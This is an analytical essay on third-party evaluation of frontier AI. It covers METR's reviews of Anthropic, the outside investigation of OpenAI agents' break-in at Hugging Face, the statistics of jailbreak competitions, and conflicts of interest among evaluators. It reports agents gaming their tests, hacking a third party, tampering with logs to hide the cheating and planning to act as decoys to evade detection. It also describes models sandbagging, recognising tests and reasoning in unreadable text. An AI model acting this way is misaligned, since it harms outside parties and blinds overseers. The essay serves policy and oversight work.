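The estimate is also a poor basis for a rule with a fixed threshold. If a law imposed extra duties on a developer once AI had doubled its speed, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would not settle whether the developer had reached that threshold. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, such as those with clear right answers, and the results may not hold for messier work like choosing which research to pursue. The assessment also doesn't show how fast OpenAI or Google is moving.

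These uncertainties matter for forecasts based on the report. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. The extrapolation could be right, but it treats a trend in benchmark scores as a trend in research as a whole.

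Anthropic's reason for the redactions has merit. If the hidden material describes methods that make AI research faster, publishing it would spread the acceleration that worries METR. But as with bounty reports, this is no reason to hide it from a government that can keep secrets. METR made it easier for officials to ask Anthropic for specific material by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If the redactions had been unmarked, officials would have had to guess what to ask for.

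Even for the unredacted version, METR relied largely on data that Anthropic supplied and on interviews with its staff. Anthropic had mixed incentives. It was preparing to sell shares to investors, who might welcome fast progress, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down. It is hard to tell whether these incentives affected the evidence, or in which direction.

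### From OpenAI's offices to the Senate

METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in reached lawmakers more directly than any of its risk reviews. OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that its agents were responsible for the break-in. It then let three outsiders work at its offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization.

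In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the behavior of agents that had used an unauthorized message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but their data proved too limited, so OpenAI invited them back twice to review more of it and run further experiments, according to the full report. They spent six days there in all and published on August 26. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases noted in the report.

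This was a much better result than METR later got at Anthropic, where the most informative evidence stayed secret. However, a statement about redactions covers only what investigators saw. Wijk and colleagues say the investigation's scope was June 26 to July 13. But Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data on only one week of the operation.

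According to the same letter, other researchers later found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently using it to communicate for weeks. If the posts are genuine, these researchers found on a public website a part of the operation that OpenAI may not have shown to the evaluators it invited in. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether the company had given the invited evaluators data on the German site, and whether it had refused any of their requests.

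Senator Blumenthal cited METR's investigation in his letter two weeks after it was published, noting that some agents had planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys so that others could avoid detection. A developer can also offer lawmakers an outside report as a substitute for the evidence behind it. When Representative Casar requested logs from OpenAI, the company's reply of August 31 pointed to METR and Redwood's work and to its own publications. His office complained in a follow-up letter that OpenAI had failed to release the logs.

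Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and objected that OpenAI had redacted many important details from its own account. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the outside investigation as incomplete and limited in scope. Hawley then chaired a hearing on September 30, listed as the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026). Hawley said Altman declined an invitation to appear. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified and was probably the witness with the most direct knowledge of the evidence.

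Chris Painter told U.S. senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 joined a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

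Painter also clarified that the agents' main aim was to cheat on their tests, and that they hacked Hugging Face as part of that effort. They then spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs. This matters to lawmakers because better defenses at Hugging Face might have stopped the break-in, but not the cheating or the cover-up.

This is the clearest case so far of a third party informing lawmakers about a frontier model. The senators already knew about the hack from OpenAI, which had published a blog post and given a technical presentation about it. The outsiders added an account that OpenAI had not written, and a witness whom senators could question in public when the company's chief executive would not come.

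It is harder to show that the testimony changed anyone's mind. Hawley called for a law making companies liable for attacks by their agents at the hearing, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), but he had called OpenAI's conduct reckless three weeks earlier. Other senators disagreed about whether stricter rules would help China overtake the United States, which no investigation of OpenAI's logs could settle. Senator Andy Kim worried that many similar incidents might never become public. METR could investigate this one only because OpenAI disclosed it and gave METR access.

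Blumenthal's letter relays warnings from safety researchers, including some OpenAI had relied on for the Hugging Face investigation, that technical changes in the newer model GPT-6 Astra could make such investigations harder. Investigators who depend on agents' written reasoning will learn less if they cannot read it, and Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told senators at the hearing that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in partly non-English text that people could not fully understand.

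### Do developers change anything?

METR's reviews led Anthropic to correct a fact and revise its reports. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is a systematic attempt to determine whether outside findings lead developers to change the models themselves. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler wrote it for the Belfer Center, part of the Harvard Kennedy School.

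Researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They then picked out 211 adverse findings that came from actual tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might count as a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

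For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers found such a response to 25 of the findings and none to the other 154, or 86%.

Governments did not respond much more often. The researchers found documented use in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, about 19%, and only one of these cases involved binding action.

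Developers may have acted on some of the serious findings in the 86%. A company may fix a weakness without announcing it, perhaps because an announcement would help attackers find similar ones. It may also announce a fix without crediting the outsider, or have started work on the fix before the outsider's report arrived. The study counts all of these as cases without a documented response. It would probably count Anthropic's correction about the reasoning trace the same way, since the company changed its report and not a model or safeguard.

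The sample is also limited to published reports, so it omits whatever bounty hunters found under nondisclosure agreements and whatever safety institutes told developers in private. Developers may respond better to private findings, because they can fix the problem without embarrassment, or worse, because nobody is watching. The sample ends in August 2026, so it also leaves out METR's November assessment of Anthropic and anything that comes from the embedded assessors OpenAI announced that month.

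Still, a government that relies on public information cannot tell whether a developer quietly fixed a flaw or did nothing. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make developers respond more consistently. For the chemist's checklist trick, the developer might have to reply to the report by a certain date and describe its fix, and the chemist could then try the attack again.

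## How can anyone tell whether an outside finding is sound?

An evaluator with an employee's access can still ask the wrong question or misread the answer. More access, which is mainly what the researchers who criticized OpenAI's embedded assessments to NPR wanted, would not by itself prevent this. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised this problem in September, soon after the leaders of frontier AI companies promised to let evaluators in. Evaluation methods are also immature. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports both points, because its estimate of the speedup was still very uncertain after eleven weeks with private data.

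A government that receives an outsider's result needs to check whether someone else can reproduce it, whether the judge scored it correctly, whether the test measures the danger it is meant to measure, and whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do.

### Getting the same result twice

A finding is reproducible if another competent person who repeats the test gets much the same result. This is difficult with language models because their output is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose the chemist's checklist trick produces dangerous advice in one attempt out of five. An official who tries it five times has a 33% chance of seeing only refusals, and might wrongly dismiss the report. The official would need to try it 14 times to bring that chance below 5%.

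The official must also test the same thing the chemist tested. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) advises evaluators to report the model's version, its settings and any standing instructions it had received. They should also explain how they calculated the score and, if another AI model did the scoring, give that model's version and the prompt it was given.

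Some of this information is too dangerous to publish. ISED would have evaluators describe how they built a set of questions about weapons but keep the questions secret, and send jailbreak methods only to trusted recipients such as the developer or a safety institute. Readers of the public version then can't repeat the test. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal aimed at a leading AI conference, suggests weakening a conclusion until the accessible evidence can support it. It also describes auditors who could receive the sensitive material. They would need expertise in the subject, independence from the organization making the claim, and an established way to protect secrets. Candidates include METR and several national safety institutes.

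### Measuring the right thing, and trying hard enough

An official may reproduce a result exactly and still learn little about the danger. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating Claims About AI* that validity depends on the claim as well as the measurement. A high score on a virology exam, for example, is only weak evidence that a model could guide a novice through making a virus, because the novice also needs materials, practical skill and a way to notice mistakes.

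Salaudeen and colleagues mainly worry about companies that exaggerate their models' abilities, but outsiders can exaggerate dangers in the same way. Someone who gets a model to write what looks like a recipe for a nerve agent may not know that the recipe would fail, or that any library has a better one. Scores can also mislead, because 90% might be excellent or merely good depending on the test, as Manheim points out in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*.

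Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including Britain, the United States and the EU, have agreed on advice for evaluators through their safety institutes and other government bodies. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators define what they want to measure before they start and state what the test leaves out. It also warns that evaluators who automate their scoring may drift toward testing whatever a machine can score easily. In biology, that would favor multiple-choice questions over tests of a model's advice on a failed experiment, although the advice might matter more to someone making a weapon.

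A model may also do well because its training data contained the test. NIST started a program in July 2026 that tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The program begins with models that interpret images as well as text, so it will not help with questions about weapons for some time.

A poor score, by contrast, may mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability. One success shows that a model can do something dangerous, but a failure is informative only if the testers made a serious effort. An official should ask how many attempts the testers made at each question, what tools the model had, and whether they used a version that does not refuse requests. If evaluators adjust their prompts between runs, the network advises them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score.

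These adjustments can also inflate a score. Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly whichever prompt the tester uses. If the tester tries 50 prompts, each on 100 questions, and the results vary independently, the best prompt will score about 61% by luck. Testers can avoid this by choosing the prompt with one set of questions and measuring the model's ability with another.

### Why a count of successes is not a risk estimate

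Imagine that two companies hold public competitions in which people try to get advice about weapons from a model. The numbers below are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 600 | 60 |
| Attempts | 120,000 | 1,200 |
| Attack success rate | 0.5% | 5% |
| Participants | 400 | 40 |
| Participants who succeeded at least once | 12 (3%) | 20 (50%) |
| Different methods, after removing duplicates | 4 | 15 |

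Suppose testers made a hundred times as many attempts to break Model A as Model B, and had ten times as many successes. A newspaper that reported only the successes would make Model A look ten times as dangerous, even though attacks on Model B succeeded at ten times the rate. Outside reports often omit the number of attempts, because people send in the attacks that worked and forget the rest. For example, the 139 methods from the CAMLIS exercise came without any public count of failures.

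Model A's total also depends heavily on a few people. Only 12 participants succeeded, and one expert might have contributed 450 of the 600 successes by repeating a trick in slightly different words, which a prize for each success would encourage. In that case, the total would reflect the expert's persistence and the prize rules more than the model's weakness. Removing the duplicates leaves four methods. That count is more useful to an engineer who has to block them, although a criminal needs only one method that works.

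Even at an attack success rate of 0.5% per attempt, someone who makes 200 independent attempts on Model A has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The comparison between the models may also be unfair, because Model B's 40 participants might all have been specialists.

None of these figures measures risk, which also depends on how many people want to do harm and how much a successful attack would help them. If chemists read the answers and found accurate, useful advice in 60 of Model A's successes but in none of Model B's, Model A would be more worrying after all.

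### What zero successes prove

Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the others, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. When *p* is 1%, this is about 4.9%. A true rate of 1% or more would therefore produce 300 failures less than one time in twenty, so statisticians give about 1% as the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence.

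The rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the true success rate when every attempt in a test fails. The limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts. Thirty failed attempts are compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, and 3,000 with a rate of 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower than the limit, or zero, but the test can't establish that. This uncertainty matters because attackers can keep trying. At a true rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

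Ordinary test scores need a similar range. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% confidence interval for its performance on similar questions runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better. NIST AI 800-3, a technical report, describes a statistical method for handling this uncertainty and tests it on 22 frontier models and three well-known benchmarks. The method often gives a more precise estimate than current techniques.

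All this arithmetic holds only if the attempts are independent, and real attackers' attempts rarely are. Suppose that ten people made the 300 attempts, and each of them tried 30 wordings of one idea. If an idea is bad, all 30 wordings fail. In the extreme case, the 300 attempts amount to only ten independent ones, and the upper limit on the share of ideas that work rises from 1% to 26%.

An attacker's chance of success can also rise with practice because, as CAISI notes, attackers keep looking for new attacks and fit them to a particular target. In Anthropic's public demonstration of February 2025, a tester who had stopped on the fifth day would have reported zero successes and calculated a very low upper limit on the success rate, just before four people got through. Once somebody shares a working method, the success rate can rise suddenly for everyone who uses it.

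The rule of three is therefore misleading for Anthropic's newer safeguards, which withstood 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. It would put the upper limit on an attacker's chance of success at about one in 66,000, but the result doesn't justify giving a minister that assurance. It is better understood as a measure of how much effort the attackers made. To judge how reassuring it is, an official needs to know how skilled they were and how many different approaches they tried.

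### When the judge is wrong

Competent judges can disagree about whether an attack succeeded, as they did at DEF CON over the ranking of doctors. When successes are rare, judges can agree often by chance, so a high rate of agreement, which organizers sometimes cite, is not enough to show that the judging was sound. Two judges who each accept 5% of submissions at random will agree on about 90% of them, because both reject nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If two judges with the same 5% acceptance rate agreed 95% of the time, kappa would be only about 0.47, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

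Large competitions use AI judges to decide which attacks succeeded, and a judge that rarely makes mistakes can still accept more failed attacks than successful ones. Suppose participants make 10,000 attempts, of which 100 succeed. The judge recognizes 90 of the 100 and wrongly accepts 1% of the 9,900 failures. That adds 99 false successes, so more than half of the 189 attacks it accepts did not work. The published success rate would be almost double the true one.

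People can read the 189 accepted attacks and throw out the false ones, but this won't recover the ten real successes that the judge missed. The international network therefore advises evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample, which would include rejected attempts. ISED adds that a model used to count refusals may repeat the same kind of mistake and push the total in one direction, which collecting more answers would not correct.

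Appeals help correct only one of the two kinds of judging error. UK AISI reviewed every appeal in the first Gray Swan competition, which protected participants when the judge rejected an attack that had worked. But participants have no reason to appeal when the judge accepts an attack that failed, so a competition with a good appeals process and no audit of accepted attacks will probably overstate the number of successes.

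Judging also takes time. A human judge who spent 30 seconds on each of the 271,588 attempts in the second Gray Swan competition, whose results came out in 2026, would have needed about 2,260 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A safety institute that accepted reports of any kind would have a harder job, because the attacks in the competition had a clearly defined goal.

AI writing tools make the imbalance worse, because a person now needs only a minute to produce a long, fluent and technical-looking report about a flaw that does not exist. If an institute gets 500 reports a month, 25 of them sound, and an expert needs an hour to reject each of the others, that work will occupy three people full time. The chemist's report may then wait for weeks in the same queue, and a tired reviewer may reject it.

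An institute can require the full conversation, the number of failed attempts and a way to rerun the attack automatically, and send reports to an expert only after the rerun works. This would filter out many worthless reports with little effort. But a strict threshold for how often an attack must work also excludes attacks that rarely succeed but do great harm. For attacks involving weapons, it seems better to rerun the attack automatically a hundred times than to require that it work half the time, as OpenAI's public bounty does for hijacked agents.

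### Models that recognize a test

An evaluation that finds no problems is weaker evidence of safety if the model can tell it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research warned in May 2026 that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless throughout an evaluation and act differently after release. It may also sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability.

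Suppose a model behaves well in 300 tests of whether it will deceive its user, but its reasoning traces show that it suspected a test in 240 of them. Only the other 60 are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. By the earlier arithmetic, the upper limit on its rate of deception rises from 1% to about 5%. Even 5% may be too low, because the model may have had suspicions it did not write down, and the 60 tests that seemed real to it may have been the ones with the least temptation.

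*Evaluation Awareness*, a paper by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning traces. IAPS fears that competition may push developers toward models that no longer reason in readable text. It also thinks that METR, Apollo and CAISI lack the time and access to test for sandbagging rigorously.

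Models also cheat on tests in ways that raise their scores, as UK AISI found in its cyber evaluations. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* described how hard it is for evaluators to work out how a model that detects it is being watched would behave in real use. Because sandbagging lowers scores while cheating raises them, an official can't assume that the true danger is higher, or lower, than the score.

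Test results can mislead even if the model doesn't intend it. Gasser and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI's Measurement Trap* that tests are subject to the same competitive pressures as products. Companies learn what evaluators look for, and their models come to do well on it. If a developer keeps training a model until it passes a test for deception, the pass may show only that the training worked on that test. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore includes an analysis of whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. An outsider can't do this analysis without knowing how the developer trained the model.

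Bad results can also be in doubt if a model recognizes that it is being tested, since it might attack a target because it thinks the scenario is a game. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, UK AISI checked for this by replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was real. The model attacked just as often, so the finding held up. A developer could run a similar check on good behavior by making the test more realistic and seeing whether the behavior continues.

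### Guidance, checklists and a second team

The US government has begun to write standards for this work. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced CAISI's draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, covering how to choose a test, run it, and analyze and report the results. CAISI took comments until the end of March. The guide is voluntary, and CAISI wants it to help testers, buyers of AI systems, and other readers of evaluation reports. The international network built on the guide for the guidance it completed in July.

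Both documents cover automated tests, the easiest kind to standardize. The network's guidance explicitly excludes red teaming, uplift studies and tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and it refers readers elsewhere for most questions about agents. NIST is working on uplift separately, and CAISI expects to write guidelines for more kinds of evaluation. For now, there is good official advice on how to read a multiple-choice score but much less on how to read a jailbreak report, which is what outsiders are most likely to send.

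Researchers have tried to fill some of the gaps with reporting checklists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers chemical and biological tests in developers' model reports. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on interviews with ten experts, covers the context of an evaluation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic studies misrepresent what AI can do, offers a checklist called VERSIO-AI for studies that test models as sold. It suggests adding VERSIO-AI to a field's existing checklist where there is one. Checklists make omissions such as a missing model version easy to see, but they can't reveal that a tester gave up too early and described the effort as thorough.

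The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organizations, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations in a standard called AEF-1. METR has used the AEF-1 checklist. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in the standard's rules on conflicts of interest. But even perfect rules on conflicts of interest would not make a test valid, because an evaluator with no ties to the developer can still choose bad questions.

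More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want developers to embed evaluators from several organizations and encourage them to publish where their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's own employees. Such disagreement is valuable to officials, who could otherwise mistake one team's judgment for a measurement.

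Tests are hard for a second team to repeat because evaluators don't want developers to see their questions and developers don't want to release their models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to increase trust in tests of private models by running the tests in cryptographically secure environments. If this works, a safety institute might be able to rerun a private test without either side revealing its secrets.

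The Frontier Model Forum also backs outside assessments that confirm a company's results. Rerunning the original test is the quickest way to confirm a result, and it catches flukes. It won't catch a flaw in the test's design, because the second team will repeat the flaw. To catch a design flaw, the second team has to write its own test of the same claim, which takes longer and needs more people with rare skills.

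Governments can't afford to have a second team check every report, so they should save these checks for results that would justify releasing a dangerous model or restricting one. When Claude Fable 5 was restricted in June 2026, for example, a second team could have given the same task to a few rival models. Officials would then not have had to rely on Anthropic's own comparison afterward.

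## Who chooses and pays the evaluators, and does it bias them?

An evaluator has a conflict of interest when it stands to gain or lose from what it finds. A conflict does not make a finding wrong, but officials who cannot repeat the test have to decide how far to trust the people who ran it. Checking the result with a second team helps much less if the same company chose both teams and both hope to be invited back. Conflicts can also bias evaluators in different directions, so a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

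### Payment, selection and access

Some evaluators charge the companies they test. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks clients for fair market value, because it thinks the field can only grow into a mature industry if evaluators earn a proper income. Apollo refuses work where the payment depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates, and removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from work on that company. These rules prevent the crudest kind of bias, but evaluators can still be influenced by the hope of another contract, especially when there are only a few possible clients.

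Letting a developer choose its evaluators can cause bias even if it doesn't pay them, because it can pass over those with a reputation for being strict. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities that contained risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings. OpenAI had similar freedom in November 2026, when it chose its four embedded assessors and agreed on a subject with each.

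An evaluator may also fear losing access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models' abilities. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer, and the other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. Because there are so few frontier developers, losing access to one would hurt METR more than losing a client would hurt most accounting firms.

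METR admitted in its Frontier Risk Report that the need to stay on good terms with companies had influenced what it left out. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic could veto publication of the review, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). But METR could tell the public throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide.

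METR published a critical review, and Anthropic redacted nothing from it. One objection concerned Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, which was the main evidence that the model could not replace a junior researcher. Anthropic had followed up with five employees whose first answers implied a higher risk. METR thought this could push answers toward lower risk, though it saw no sign of strong pressure. An evaluator afraid to criticize Anthropic would probably have left this objection out. METR may still have softened other passages for fear of losing access, and readers cannot tell whether it left out other criticism.

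### METR's money and personal ties

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, funding from AI companies, or donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. METR says most of its income comes from donations by foundations and individuals, and only a small part from its contract with the EU AI Office.

METR accepts large numbers of free tokens, the units of text in which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are as good as money and that METR's are worth millions of dollars. This objection is only partly right. An evaluator has to use a model to test it, and nobody expects a restaurant inspector to pay for food samples. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, which amounts to a subsidy. METR could help readers judge how much the subsidy matters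 by publishing the value of the tokens it gets from each company and what share it used for evaluations.

Gyges also traces some of METR's money back to people with a stake in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, supported the organization METR split off from, and its main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR seems to have mostly ended that connection, but it received $10 million from a program at the research organization RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. That suspicion justifies asking about the terms of the grant, but it isn't evidence of a hidden deal.

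Personal ties between evaluators and developers are better documented. Curi (2026) reported in September, in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left for METR. METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

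The timing is a good answer to doubts about the investigation, but not to doubts about METR's later assessment of OpenAI, which was announced in November, when Christiano was already on the board. METR could address those doubts by keeping the investigator off that assessment and saying so.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has also worked from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw, and doubts that METR could meet that standard.

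METR's conflict policy asks staff to describe any possible conflict in full, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the description would trust the assessment materially less. The test is sensible, but METR itself decides whether it has passed. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, applies this test to the whole field by asking readers to imagine oil companies whose investors fund charities that fund the companies' environmental inspectors.

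One evaluator on METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this, but the checklist it used, from the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, requires evaluators to state only whether staff work for the developer during the evaluation, so METR could truthfully answer no. Disclosure was better than silence, but someone hoping for a job at a company should not be judging it, and METR could have taken that person off the assessment.

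Bak-Coleman found that the same question misses people who have just left a developer. METR credits a former OpenAI employee with work on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't mention their earlier job. Similarly, a former OpenAI consultant who contributed to the company's published account of GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the model. Scientific journals usually ask about past interests as well. *PNAS*, for example, counts those from the previous 48 months.

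### Evaluators with other business

In February 2025 Scale AI announced that it would be the first independent evaluator for the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. The government would help create the tests, and independent organizations would run them. Four months later Meta paid about $14.3 billion for roughly 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. OpenAI then wound down its business with Scale.

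Scale was independent when CAISI chose it, but Meta, a frontier developer, now owns half of it. Scale therefore has a reason to favor Meta's models and to be hard on those of Meta's rivals. This does not discredit Scale's chemistry test, DualChem, because CAISI could rerun it. But outsiders cannot check whether the private questions suit one company's models. CAISI would be wise to have someone else test Meta's models. It would also be wise to limit what Scale's owners can see, since Scale could learn about weaknesses in competitors' models.

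AEF-1 would not clearly prevent a developer's competitor from investing in the company that evaluates the developer. It bars the developer from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so, though evaluators must disclose any shares a competitor holds in them. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which Anthropic invested in in April 2025 and OpenAI appointed as an assessor in November 2026. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but Anthropic competes with OpenAI and could benefit if Goodfire reported serious problems there.

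Accenture has a different conflict of interest. It evaluates Anthropic, but in December 2025 the two companies also announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture earns money by helping large companies adopt AI, so a finding that Claude was dangerous could reduce its sales and harm its relationship with Anthropic. This might matter more than any fee for the evaluation, and banning such fees would not remove the conflict.

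After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States addressed a similar problem with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, because that business can be worth more than the audit. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that evaluators should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Under such a rule, Accenture would have to choose between the partnership and the evaluation.

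Gray Swan is more likely to exaggerate danger than to hide it, because every successful attack in its competitions helps promote the security services it sells. Appeals do not expose attacks that the judge wrongly accepted, so a government that funds such a contest could pay someone with no financial stake in the results to recheck a random sample of the accepted attacks.

### Shared beliefs and the government's own wishes

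Evaluators may also agree with developers too readily because they share an outlook. Many people at safety organizations and AI companies have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has given a lot of money to AI safety. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* cites researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology who fear an ideological "monoculture", in which people with mutual friends and similar theories of AI risk check one another's work.

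These ties attract two opposite criticisms. Gyges thinks METR is too close to Anthropic to criticize it effectively, while other critics object to its staff's links to effective altruism, a movement whose warnings the Trump administration has treated with hostility. METR's record doesn't fit either criticism neatly. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the company's models was low, which an alarmist would be unlikely to do, but it also described the company's evidence as inadequate.

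Shared beliefs probably influence which questions evaluators ask more than which answers they reach. A team that worries most about loss of control will look for sabotage and may never ask whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice. Recusal doesn't solve this, because a colleague with the same outlook would replace the person who stepped aside. An official can get a wider view by commissioning people from different fields, such as biologists, bank examiners and consumer protection experts.

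A government can also want a particular result. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. The US commerce secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. An administration that wants other countries to buy American models has an interest in such a finding. METR, working without help from any of the companies, had also found DeepSeek's models some months behind the best American ones. That makes CAISI's finding on performance easier to believe, but it does not confirm the claims about security.

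The CAMLIS report remains unpublished, which suggests that the government may suppress unwelcome findings as well as promote useful ones. An evaluator that depends on government contracts may therefore have to worry about pleasing two clients. METR faces less of this pressure than most evaluators because its government income is small.

### What happened in Gujarat

These cases show that evaluators have reasons to be biased, but no experiment has measured how much those reasons affect AI evaluations. The closest evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where many factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The factories chose and paid the auditors.

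*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a test of another system, run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two roughly equal groups. One group kept the old arrangement. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

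Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts.

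In Gujarat, some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so their reporting changed with their incentives. This matters for AI because evaluators often defend their independence by pointing to their integrity.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho, brought the experiment into the debate on AI auditing as evidence that an audit's reliability depends on how auditors are chosen and paid. The experiment is stronger evidence for a central pool and neutral assignment than the example of credit ratings, because the researchers compared similar factories instead of explaining a crisis afterward. But it changed several things at once, so its results don't separate the effect of assigning auditors at random from the effect of auditors knowing that someone might repeat their measurements.

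The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. A technician can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but no comparable instrument exists for a model's tendency to deceive. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. If a second team disagreed with METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its speed, a regulator could not assume that either team was dishonest. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be even harder, because nobody would know the right answer.

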